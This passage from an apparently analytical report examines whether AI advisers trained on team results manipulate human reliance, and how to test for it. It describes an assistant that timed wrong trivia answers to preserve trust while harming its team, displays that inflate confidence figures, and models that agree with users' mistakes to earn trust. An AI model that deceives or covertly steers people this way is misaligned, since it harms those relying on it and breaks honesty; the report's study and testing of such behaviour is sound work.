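The robot does worse if the second assumption is wrong. When the simulated people started with low trust and ignored advice they distrusted, a robot that expected them to do the opposite of what it advised scored −809 on average, against −711 for a robot with the right assumption. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, ended at 0.22 instead of 0.48. Adding a reward for gaining trust, which faded over the mission, improved the first robot's score to −763. This closed only part of the gap, and such a reward would be risky where people already trust too much, as the simulated table-clearing runs show.

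#### An assistant that works against the team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested with real people whether a system can exploit a model of trust. Twenty-five teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points given to correct answers, and the students learned the correct answer after every round.

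For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, unknown to the students, its objective was to harm the team. Frequent errors would have lost their trust, so it planned when to answer wrongly by predicting how they would divide their points. One version made these predictions with a small neural network, and another used a simpler psychological model. Teams scored significantly lower with the neural network version than in their own earlier rounds (p < 0.01). The drop with the psychological model could be due to chance (p = 0.12), although a later abstract of *Learning to Lie* reports that this model predicted trust almost as well.

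The students gave the assistant fewer points as it made more errors, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent serious harm. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or harder questions may explain part of the drop. But those causes can't easily explain the significant difference between the two versions (p < 0.05).

The assistant in this study was rewarded when the team lost, so it gave right answers only to keep enough trust for later wrong ones. Under a team objective, right answers earn reward directly, and a wrong answer increases the total reward only if its effect on reliance is worth more than the lost decision. The study shows that a fairly simple prediction of trust is good enough to plan with, and that people who see every result may still react too slowly. It doesn't show that a model trained on team results would mislead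 its team. Such a model could use the same method to steer reliance, and the danger arises when its objective is slightly wrong, for example in the weight given to human effort. The method also needs immediate information about who was right, which many workplaces lack.

### Skill that the score leaves out

Long use can also change what people are able to do alone, but a team score counts this only where they still act alone. Suppose a clinician's unaided accuracy falls by ten points. The team's accuracy falls by five points if the clinician follows the model on half the scans, but by only one point if the clinician follows it on nine scans in ten. So if training increases reliance, the score reflects less of the lost skill.

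Training on team results can even reward a model when the person using it loses skill. Suppose a model is right on 90% of scans and a clinician on 70%, and the clinician follows the model half the time, so the team is right on 80%. A year later, the clinician is out of practice, is right on only 60% alone, and follows the model nine times in ten, so the team is right on 87%. The team's score has risen by seven points, even though the clinician has become worse at reading scans and probably also at noticing when the model is wrong.

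*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines quantities that separate these changes. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost a tool after using it for some time with people who never had it. The habituation effect compares people who have used the tool all along with people using it for the first time. These invented results after one year show how the two effects work.

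| | Has the tool today | Doesn't have the tool today |
|---|---|---|
| Used it all year | 85% right | 72% right |
| Never used it before | 88% right | 80% right |

Without the tool, regular users score 72 and people who have never used it score 80, a skilling effect of −8 points. With the tool, regular users score 85 and new users score 88, a habituation effect of −3. The tool's overall benefit is 5 points, the difference between regular users who have the tool (85) and people who never had it (80). A hospital that tested its regular users with and without the tool would find a benefit of 13 points, but 8 of those would be skill the users had lost by using the tool.

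Wang and Baiocchi propose ways to measure these effects but report no measurements of skill loss. Their review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance found only 51 that examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. The effect may differ between tools in size and even direction, since people can also learn from a tool's advice.

Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse an algorithm that takes into account how the person it advises learns. The algorithm chooses which pieces of information the person considers, and the person decides and gradually learns how much each piece matters. The algorithm can pick information the person already knows how to use, which gives better decisions now, or more informative items that the person will misjudge until they have learned. In their model, giving more weight to the future, or advising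 a person who learns better, shifts the algorithm's choice towards the more informative items, and both accuracy and understanding improve.

A clinician might diagnose 75% of patients correctly with a familiar test. With a better but unfamiliar test, the clinician might diagnose 65% of the first ten patients correctly and 85% of those who follow. After 20 patients, both tests would have produced the same number of correct diagnoses. An adviser scored on fewer than 20 patients therefore does better by always recommending the familiar test.

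*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) extends this analysis to tests whose results are correlated. The best adviser varies its recommendations at first so that people learn how useful each test is, then settles on the most useful ones. The varied phase should last longer when the correlation is stronger. An adviser that never varies its recommendations enough for people to learn can do arbitrarily worse than one that does.

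These results complicate the case for scoring one decision at a time. An adviser scored this way has no incentive to express false certainty for a later benefit, but it also has no incentive to teach, because the benefits of teaching come in later decisions too.

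## Where does calibrating reliance end and manipulating it begin?

An adviser can steer reliance by varying its recommendations so that people learn, or by feigning certainty to win their trust. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has a standard for judging such influence. Under that standard, people's trust should match what the system can do. Lee and See give designers this rule: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

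### Trust that matches the system

In Lee and See's sense, trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's capability. People overtrust a system if they trust it more than its capability warrants, and distrust it if they trust it less. Trust that is right on average also needs resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when the system's capability does. If a radiologist trusts a program that is right on 65% of scans as much as one that is right on 95%, that trust has poor resolution. Trust also needs specificity, meaning that it is tied to the right part of the system at the right time. A radiologist may have good reason to trust a program on lumps but not on tiny calcium deposits, or to trust it less since the hospital bought a new scanner.

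Lee and See recommend displays that show people how well a system has done in the past and how its performance varies with the situation. In an experiment they cite, Montgomery and Sorkin varied the brightness of information sources according to their reliability, and people gave the reliable sources more weight. Other features raise trust without carrying any information about the system. Cool colours and a balanced layout can make people trust a website more, and a formal photograph of the author makes a research article seem more trustworthy.

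Trust can therefore come to match a system's capability for bad reasons. In an invented example, a program is right on 90% of clear scans and 65% of blurred ones, and half the scans are clear. Radiologists working alone are right on 80% of both kinds, so they should follow the program on clear scans only. One radiologist knows the program's record, while another distrusts computers and takes 15 points off any figure the program shows.

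| Radiologist | Confidence shown on clear scans | How often the radiologist thinks the program is right on them | Follows it on | Scans read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the record | 90% | 90% | Clear scans | 85% |
| Discounts the figures | 90% | 75% | No scans | 80% |
| Discounts the figures | 99% | 84% | Clear scans | 85% |

The false 99% raises accuracy by five points and makes the sceptical radiologist's reliance exactly right. It even brings that radiologist's belief closer to the truth, at 84% instead of 75%. The first and last rows show the same team accuracy and the same pattern of reliance. But the two radiologists reached that behaviour in different ways, and the team's score leaves out the effects of this difference. If a patient asks how sure the program was, only the radiologist who saw an honest figure can answer correctly.

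### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers distinguish manipulation from both force and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) surveys several rival accounts, each of which fits only some cases.

Some philosophers describe manipulation as interfering with a person's reasoning. Defining it as bypassing reasoning, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, would exclude almost everything an adviser does. A radiologist who accepts an inflated figure is still reasoning, but from a false premise. Massimo Renzo's version of the interference view fits the sceptical radiologist well. He thinks manipulators deliberately use people's ability to respond to reasons to make them do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason.

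Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters most, and emotions ought to fit the situation, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short of these ideals. This covers false confidence figures as well as an explanation that contains only true statements but dwells on a minor detail. Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator must see the resulting belief as faulty or whether the belief only has to be faulty. The second version is easier to apply to a trained model because it doesn't require the model to have an opinion about the belief.

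Others treat hiddenness as the central feature of manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It can cost people money, but they consider the damage to autonomy, people's ability to govern their own choices, more serious. The main objection to requiring hiddenness is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are obvious, yet most people call them manipulative.

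Manipulators can also differ in what they hide. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user doesn't know about. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. A model trained on team results may have no secret objective, because the radiologist wants correct readings too. But it can still hide its method, as with the false 99%, and a definition that covers only hidden objectives would miss this.

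Nagging and guilt trips better fit accounts that treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will otherwise be upset. A program could similarly ask "Are you sure?" after every disagreement until the radiologist gives in, without saying anything false or hiding anything.

### Can a trained model manipulate anyone?

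These accounts mostly concern people, who have motives. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how the concept of manipulation applies to AI systems whose designers never intended it. They examine four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

"Incentive" here has the same meaning as in the earlier sections. To find one, researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the system's action, through some feature of the person, to the system's score. A team objective contains such a path by design, since the output affects the person's decision and the decision determines the score. The incentive to influence people is therefore present whether the influence is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system for ordering maths exercises would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students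 believe. So an incentive alone can't distinguish calibrating reliance from manipulating it, although changing the incentives may be the best way to stop a model from manipulating people.

Some definitions of manipulation also require that the influencer benefits. Kenton and colleagues, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, apply this to AI by asking whether the person's response benefits the system in some way. Under a team objective, anything that raises the score would meet this requirement, even a clear and honest explanation, so it is more useful to ask whose benefit the score measures.

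Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This definition separates systematic patterns from accidents. The display that Vodrahalli and colleagues trained has only two adjustable numbers and doesn't plan, but training set those numbers based on their predicted effect on people, and the researchers knew this. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without knowing it if they aim at a result and are reckless about how they get it. That description could fit a developer who trains a model on team results and never checks how the model achieves them. Carroll and colleagues also stress that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

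Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. Influence that people are aware of is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. It is hard to decide what people must be aware of, since they may not know the rule a system follows, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Hiding something from a person doesn't always manipulate them. For example, a second radiologist who agrees not to see the first one's reading hasn't been tricked.

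Harm is the hardest feature to judge. Richens and colleagues say an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, but applying this test requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. The false 99% is harmless if the radiologist would have ignored an honest figure, but it may be harmful if the radiologist would otherwise have spent a month seeing the program's results. Carroll and colleagues note that an influence with good outcomes may still be harmful if it overrides people's deliberation.

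### The defence of nudges

That last point is central to a long argument about nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone deliberately introduces to help people make better choices. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level is nudging customers. A surgeon who recommends an operation by saying that 90% of patients survive it is also nudging, since some evidence suggests that fewer patients would agree if told that 10% die.

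Defenders of nudges answer the charge of manipulation by arguing that influence is often unavoidable. The surgeon has to mention one of the two figures first, and something has to be at eye level. The designers of an AI adviser also have to choose its colours, how many decimal places it shows and the order of the possible answers, and each choice may affect how much people follow its advice.

Every display influences people, but that doesn't justify choosing one for an influence that has nothing to do with reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, and the fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the push.

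The autonomy objection applies even when the nudge works. People who don't know about an influence can't consent to it or resist it. They also can't notice when it stops serving them, which matters when they use an adviser for years. Some philosophers accept that certain nudges are manipulative but think the benefits can justify them. They treat whether an influence is manipulative and whether it is wrong as separate questions, though the two are easy to confuse.

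### Five questions to ask of an output

The accounts above suggest five questions about any output that changes how much someone follows a model.

- Is the signal true, taken the way the person will take it? If people have learned that a displayed 95% means 80%, it misleads nobody. A true statement can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues' example is someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes.
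- Would it still work if the person knew about it? One can imagine a note next to the output that explains how the system chose it.
- Does it improve the person's grasp of this case? The person should be better able to tell whether to follow the model here, and not just be readier to follow it everywhere.
- Whose payoff does the score measure? More reliance isn't always a sign that someone else benefits. The National Academies describe situations where people should rely on an AI that is less accurate than they are, because it frees them for something more important. But a hospital that wants faster readings may disagree with its radiologists about what is more important.
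- Would the person endorse it on reflection? Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what influence they want and, afterwards, whether they approve of the change. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because the influence may have changed the person's standards, as it did for Bob with the conspiracy theories.

The questions about truth and disclosure give a workable definition. Steering manipulates reliance when its effect depends on a false impression, either of the case or of how the system chose its output, and the person has not knowingly agreed to this. The other questions help judge how much damage the steering does and whether anything could justify it. This definition leaves out the program that keeps asking "Are you sure?", though many philosophers would call that program manipulative. Radiologists can see its pressure and complain about it, which they can't do with a false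 figure they believe.

The table applies the questions to five cases, four of which resemble behaviour that researchers have produced in experiments.

| Case | True as the person takes it? | Works if the person knows? | Better grasp of the case? | Whose payoff? | Endorsed on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated confidence that improves decisions | No | Doubtful | No | The person's, if the designer has the costs right | Disputed |
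| Agreement with mistakes to earn trust | No | No | No | The person's, but only on other cases | Unlikely |
| Explanation that pushes towards a correct answer | Partly | Probably | Only if it points to real evidence | The person's | Depends on whether they want an answer or a skill |
| True information withheld because people misuse it | Yes, if the system doesn't misstate why | Mostly | No | The person's | Likely, if asked in advance |
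| Honest warning of low reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | The person's | Yes |

Agreeing with people's mistakes is the clearest case of manipulation. People trust the model more because they take its agreement as a sign of competence, when it agrees only because it has learned to copy them. Lu and Yin's second experiment supports the answer on disclosure, since earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect once participants knew how accurate the AI was. The benefit is also indirect, because the model lets some mistakes pass so that people will listen to it on other cases. A person who learned this would probably want to know which mistakes it had let pass.

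The honest warning passes every test, although it steers reliance as much as the others do. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, pilots who knew that a system for predicting aircraft movements was not completely reliable adjusted their trust and divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data. But a warning is honest only if its urgency matches the risk, because its tone can push people further than its content justifies. Lee and See also cite work by Bliss and colleagues in which people complied more with urgent-sounding warnings even when many were false alarms.

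### Where the tests disagree

An explanation that pushes readers towards a correct answer can pass the disclosure test and fail the truth test. Shu and colleagues' readers may have followed a verdict that the model expressed through adjectives such as "calibrated" and "structured". If so, the wording gave them a false impression, because they took the model's verdict for a description of the text. Telling them that the hints contained a verdict would probably have made them more accurate. A model with the same starting point, trained on its own verdicts, was right on about 86% of texts, and readers who knew they had a verdict of that quality would do well to follow it every time. The disguise is harmful here mainly because it is unnecessary, since an open verdict with a stated accuracy would have given readers more useful information.

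Withholding information can pass or nearly pass both of those tests and still leave people with a poorer understanding of the case. Giacchetta and colleagues' policy hid predictions on cases where people tended to decide worse after seeing them. Telling users about the policy would not give them the hidden predictions, so most of the effect would survive disclosure. Whether the lost information counts against the policy depends on whether users agreed to do without it. Scientists who analyse data without knowing which patients received the drug accept the same kind of restriction to protect their judgment. The problem in the study was the message that assistance was "not required". If it led readers to check an email less carefully, that part of the effect depended on a false impression.

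Showing people only part of the truth is harder to classify. The model that Guo and colleagues trained to pick out findings from radiologists' reports could mention an enlarged heart and leave out clear lungs. Both findings are real, but a reader who assumes that the list is complete will draw the wrong conclusion. Telling the reader that the list is a selection corrects the false impression but doesn't supply the missing finding. The robot that cleared bottles before it reached for the wine glass also selected what people saw. The order gave them an accurate impression, because the robot was just as reliable with the glass. Had it been clumsy with glasses, the same order would have misled them, even though its successes with the bottles were real.

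When the tests conflict, the truth and disclosure tests deserve more weight than the payoff test, because a designer can check them without knowing what the person values. The payoff test is the easiest to get wrong and to judge too favorably, because the training score already contains the designer's assumptions about how much effort and mistakes matter to the person. Any steering that training selects will therefore look beneficial even when those assumptions are wrong, as they were in the earlier arithmetic.

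Endorsement is important but hard to measure. People may tell an interviewer that they noticed or approve of an influence because they tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. A company may also have little interest in asking people whether they want to use its product less.

### Is it wrong to overstate confidence to people who underuse good advice?

Overstated confidence that improves decisions is the hardest of the five cases. It fails the truth test by design, yet people who saw the altered display often decided better. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead, but they also give the best argument for it. They suggest viewing the change as a nudge. People are not good with probabilities, so they may not fully absorb what an AI's 70% means, and a higher figure might help them do so.

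This argument rests on a reasonable view of communication, that a number is a means of giving someone the right idea. The sceptical radiologist ends up believing 75% when shown an honest 90%, and 84% when shown an altered 99%. If honesty means producing accurate beliefs, the designer can claim that the altered figure is more honest. The argument is stronger when someone else bears the consequences. Nudges often concern people's own health or savings, but a radiologist decides for a patient. If the radiologist misses a tumour out of distrust of computers, the patient may not care much that the confidence figures were exact.

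The first reply is that altering a figure is different from choosing how to frame it. "Ninety percent survive" and "ten percent die" are both true, and a patient can work out one from the other. Nobody can recover 90% from a displayed 99% without knowing the rule used to alter it. The fact that some framing is unavoidable therefore doesn't justify displaying a false number, which is easy to avoid.

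A second reply is that the case for altering the figure assumes a person who underuses good advice, but everyone sees the same display. A higher figure also raises the confidence of colleagues who already trust the program too much and of experts whose caution is justified, and it makes poor advice look better than it is. Altering the figure can therefore harm the patient as well as help, because the patient also depends on the radiologist to catch the program's errors.

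The benefit also depends on what people don't know. Suppose that in 100 scans the program is 99% accurate on 30, 90% accurate on another 30 and 65% accurate on the other 40. The sceptical radiologist still gets 80% right alone and takes 15 points off every figure the display shows. The altered display shows 99% for both of the better groups and the true 65% for the third. Two things could happen if the radiologist discovers the alteration.

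| Situation | What the radiologist does | Scans right in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest figures | Follows the program only on the 30 best scans | 85.7 |
| Altered figures, undiscovered | Follows it on 60 scans | 88.7 |
| Discovers the exact rule | Knows that "99%" means 94.5% on average and follows it on 60 scans | 88.7 |
| Discovers only that the program exaggerates, and takes off 30 points | Follows it on no scans | 80.0 |

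A radiologist who learns the exact rule loses nothing, because they can then interpret the false figures correctly. One who learns only that the program exaggerates stops following it, even on the 30 scans where they had already relied on it when its figures were honest. Altering the figures gains 3 scans in 100 while the radiologist is unaware and loses 5.7 in 100 once they distrust the program. It therefore improves results overall only if the radiologist stays unaware for nearly twice as long as the later distrust lasts.

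Existing experiments give mixed results. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to interpret an overconfident AI when they got feedback after every trial, which resembles discovering the rule. When Li, Yang and colleagues warned participants about overconfidence, the participants became more sceptical of both right and wrong advice. Older research on automation is also divided. According to Lee and See, people keep using a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand, and a large constant error reduces trust less than a small unpredictable one. A fixed exaggeration is a constant error, so people might adapt to it.

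But Lee and See report that between people, trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. Trust suffers badly when managers act against the intentions they have conveyed. If this carries over to machines, users who found out that a hospital had approved false figures to make them more compliant might find that harder to forgive than an honest error. Colleagues who had never used the program would then hear about it through gossip and reputation, and might come to doubt other programs whose figures are honest.

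The strongest objection is that honest alternatives may work as well. A display could show the sceptical radiologist the missing fact: "On scans like this, the program is right nine times in ten, and your own readings are right eight times in ten." Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time but got no feedback on their own answers, so the experiments can't show whether this comparison would have closed the gap without a false figure. It might not, since someone who discounts the program's accuracy figure could discount the comparison too. Seeing results, as the first radiologist did, takes longer but lets people's trust rise or fall with the program's performance.

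A defender of false confidence can still describe a situation where it looks justified because the bias is well documented, the harm is certain, honest displays have failed, and the mistakes are serious. Few developers could show that all of this holds for everyone who uses their system. Those who could would have a good excuse, but they would still be manipulating reliance.

The adjusted figure would not deceive a radiologist who had consented to it, just as people who set their watch five minutes fast to avoid being late are not deceived. The radiologist could switch on a setting labelled "adjust figures for my tendency to discount them". More simply, the program could keep the honest 90% and add that the radiologist would probably do better to accept the answer. If radiologists refused the setting after hearing what it did, the developer would learn that the unannounced version works only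 on people who would object to it.

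## How can one test whether a trained model steers reliance?

Suppose a hospital uses team results to train an AI that advises its radiologists, and the radiologists then read more scans correctly. The AI may be giving better advice, or the radiologists may have become better at judging when to follow it. They may also be following it more often on all scans because it sounds more confident, which helps if it is right on most of the scans where they disagree. The team's score rises in each case, so a test for steering has to distinguish these causes.

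### Splitting the loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, namely the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each answer is right on cases like this one and picks the better bet. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. The method uses four scores:

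- The baseline is the better of two simple rules, always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The restricted benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- The actual score is what the real person achieves.

The gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted benchmark and the actual score is the discrimination loss, the score lost by following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark to compare different tasks.

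In this invented example, a radiologist and a program disagree on 100 scans about whether there is cancer, so one of them is right each time. The program is right on 48 of the 60 scans that show lumps and on 12 of the 40 that show calcium deposits. Always following it gets 60 scans right. Following it only on lumps, a reliance level of 60%, gets 76 right. The radiologist follows it on 30 lump scans and 10 deposit scans, chosen without regard to who is right, and gets 54 right. An ideal decision-maker limited to following it on 40 scans would choose only lump scans and get 64 right. The radiologist therefore loses 12 scans by following the program too rarely and 10 by following it on the wrong scans.

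Team training could raise the score from 54 to 60 in three ways:

| Situation | Reliance level | Baseline | Benchmark | Restricted benchmark | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before team training | 40% | 60 | 76 | 64 | 54 | 12 | 10 |
| Better advice: the program stops making its 12 errors on lumps | 39% | 72 | 88 | 74 | 60 | 14 | 14 |
| Better-placed reliance: the radiologist follows it on 36 lump scans and 4 deposit scans | 40% | 60 | 76 | 64 | 60 | 12 | 4 |
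| More following everywhere: 50 lump scans and 25 deposit scans | 75% | 60 | 76 | 70 | 60 | 6 | 10 |

Better advice raises both the baseline and the benchmark, while better-placed reliance shrinks the discrimination loss. A smaller reliance loss does not prove that reliance is appropriate. When the radiologist merely follows the program more often, the discrimination loss stays at 10 but the reliance loss halves. This happens even though the radiologist now follows the program too often, because each unnecessary deposit scan adds less to the loss than each missed lump scan did.

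This split can change what an experiment seems to show. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would not have helped much.

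In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people using it that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' judgments. Such a task is a poor test for steering, because a model that pushes people to follow it in every case will get close to the best possible score.

The method needs the person's own answer to each case, and asking for it can change their behaviour. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrests, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is unique. Treating each recorded outcome as something the ideal decision-maker could have known makes the estimate too high, and grouping similar cases makes it too low, so it is best to calculate both.

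The split also doesn't show what caused a change. Either an honest message that the program usually beats the radiologist or an inflated confidence figure could produce the last row of the table. If the program inflated its confidence only on lumps, and the radiologist then followed it on all 60 lump scans but still on only 10 deposit scans, the discrimination loss would even fall to zero. So a tester also has to examine the program's outputs and how people react to them.

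### Checks on the output and the reaction

These checks work best as comparisons between the team-trained model and a twin that developers trained on the same data for standalone accuracy.

Calibration is the simplest to measure. The tester groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If the gap is larger after team training, the model's stated confidence has become less accurate. But a model that shows 95% on both certain and doubtful cases can pass this test, as in an earlier example. To catch this, the tester can sort the answers shown at 95% by the twin's confidence. If the answers the twin is sure of are always right and the rest are right only 80% of the time, team training has hidden a difference that the person could have used.

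To detect copied mistakes, the tester needs cases that people answered confidently and wrongly without the AI. Suppose people are confident on 100 cases and right on 80. The twin agrees with 76 of their right answers and 6 of their wrong ones, while the team-trained model agrees with 78 and 14. The team-trained model repeats more than twice as many mistakes, which the rise in overall agreement from 82% to 92% doesn't show. If a chatbot can read the user's opinion, the tester can also remove or reverse that opinion and see whether the chatbot's answer changes.

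Reliance on wrong answers should be measured separately, because average accuracy can rise even when wrong answers mislead people. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports how people judged 15 cases as cancer or benign, alone and with an AI. Over all 15 cases, accuracy rose from 53% to 67%. On the 12 cases that the AI got right, it rose from 52% to 77%. On the three it got wrong, it fell from 57% to 27%. One of those three was a cancer that 86% of people recognised alone, but only 46% recognised after the AI gave the wrong answer with 94% confidence. At these rates, the AI raises average accuracy only if it is right on more than about 55% of cases. If team training raises reliance on right and wrong answers equally, the model has become more persuasive without helping people tell the two apart.

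Gor and colleagues recorded players' answers before and after the AI's advice in their trivia tournaments, so they could count both kinds of error. Players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7%.

Testing with different people shows whether the gain depends on a habit that the modelled people shared. If a hospital's radiologists are 80% sceptics who gain five points from a more confident display and 20% enthusiasts who lose ten, the average still rises by two points. The tester should include experts and people who already follow the AI too readily, and report the result for the worst-off group as well as the average.

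Telling users how the developers adjusted the output tests whether the gain depends on users not knowing. Any notice might make people more cautious, so users of the unadjusted model should get a comparable notice about their version. If the adjusted model beats the unadjusted one by six points when nobody gets a notice and by one point when everybody does, five of the six points depended on users not knowing about the adjustment. This wouldn't prove that informed users respond well. When Li, Yang and colleagues warned people that an AI was overconfident, those people rejected more of its correct advice too.

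Removing the AI shows what people have learned or lost, but only if they are compared with people who never had it, as in the earlier hospital example.

### Trials that last longer than one session

In a single session, people have no time to get used to an adviser. The session measures what Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect, the difference between people using a tool for the first time and people who have never had it. The effect of permanent use is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, which a short study leaves out.

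Many trials instead decide at random for each case whether a person sees the advice, but advice on one case can change how that person handles later ones. Suppose a program is right on 85% of scans, and radiologists who always use it gradually become 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, this habit eventually adds 14 points to their accuracy. If they see the program's advice on only half their scans, the habit becomes only half as strong, and the trial measures only 7 of those points.

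A longer trial also has to track reliance on wrong answers, because a positive habituation effect can come from either growing automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends, or better judgement about when to agree. The 14 points in this example come from automation bias. In another of Wang and Baiocchi's models, radiologists learn to agree 20 points more often when the program is right and 20 points less often when it is wrong, which raises their accuracy by 20 points. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend follow-up interviews, because the direction of an effect doesn't explain people's behaviour.

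They propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some get it partway through and some lose it partway through, with chance deciding who follows which schedule. A five-week trial has ten schedules, since people can start or stop in any week from the second to the fifth. The four effects for week four come from these comparisons:

| People compared in week four | Effect |
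|---|---|
| Had the tool throughout, and never had it | Total |
| Just got it, and never had it | Immediate |
| Had it throughout, and just got it | Habituation |
| Just lost it, and never had it | Skilling |

If the tool hurts at first and helps later, people need practice before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, they may have started to follow it blindly or to ignore it. The benefit would also fade if people gradually saw through the tool's false confidence. If they never saw through it, the tool could help from the start and keep helping, which would look like success unless the trial also included the checks above.

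The design needs many participants. In simulations of growing automation bias where the full habit made people 20 points more likely to agree with the tool, the design estimated the total effect more accurately than randomising each case only with about 175 or more decision-makers. It needed about 833 for a 10-point habit and about 3,678 for a 5-point habit. A trial that gives each person the tool always or never estimates the total effect more efficiently, but it can't separate that effect into its parts.

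Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the tool stays the same and recommends a single decision. But a chatbot writes long answers and may adapt to its user, and it changes during the trial if its developer keeps training it on new results. If colleagues influence each other's opinion of the tool, the trial has to randomise whole hospitals. To study steering, the trial would also need a group that uses the standalone-trained twin, because comparing a tool with no tool doesn't isolate the effect of team training.

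### What the published studies checked

The table applies the checks to four studies from earlier sections: the altered confidence display by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the training for agreement by Amin and colleagues, the written hints by Shu and colleagues, and the policy for showing advice by Giacchetta and colleagues.

| Check | Confidence display | Training for agreement | Written hints | Showing advice |
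|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration before and after | Measured before; deliberately uncalibrated after | Shows no confidence | Show no confidence | Predictions unchanged |
| Copying of confident mistakes | Answers unchanged | Not counted separately | No first answers to compare | Predictions unchanged |
| Reliance on wrong and right advice | Main results combine them | Simulated people only | Split by who wrote the text, not by whether the hints misled | Compared with always following the advice |
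| Different people | UK residents, no experts | No | New people from the same population | New people, whom the method treats as interchangeable |
| Telling people about the adjustment | No | No | No | Partly: people knew that the AI chose when to help |
| Removing the AI | No | No | No | No |

None of the four followed people over weeks of use. In the hints trial, the average participant judged about 11 texts. Yet people can change even within a single event. In the trivia tournaments, players' error rate on questions they answered with AI advice fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. No group played without AI, so it is unclear how much of this drop came from ordinary practice.

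For the confidence display, the most serious gap is that the results are not split by whether the advice was right or wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues' model of human behaviour predicted that people would react most often to advice that was confident and wrong, because most people's first answers were right and such advice contradicted them. The altered display makes wrong advice look more confident too. Their published data on the original display include first and final answers, so other researchers could already calculate its reliance loss and discrimination loss. Doing the same for the altered display would show whether people became better at judging when to rely on the advice or only followed it more.

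The trial of the hints compared readers directly, but its group sizes need an explanation. Shu and colleagues report that random assignment put 230 people in the group with the best hints and 136, 208 and 119 in the others. If each person had been equally likely to be placed in any group, such an uneven split would almost never occur. The website may have used unequal odds, which would be harmless. But if more people gave up early in some groups, those who stayed may differ between the groups, which could account for part of the difference in accuracy.

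They also collected no demographic information and identified participants only by an anonymous browser code, so nobody can use these data to check whether the hints misled a particular group of readers. They did release the trained model, so other researchers could use it to write new hints, then show those hints to people without the texts to test whether they contain a hidden verdict.

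## What keeps the incentive in check, and at what cost?

Tests can reveal steering once a model has learned it. A developer can also try to prevent it by changing the training objective or the way people respond to the model. Most of these changes make the team's results somewhat worse, because they also remove steering that helped.

### Penalising false signals

The simplest remedy keeps the team objective and adds a penalty for misstated confidence:

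training score = average team payoff − w × log-loss of the stated confidence.

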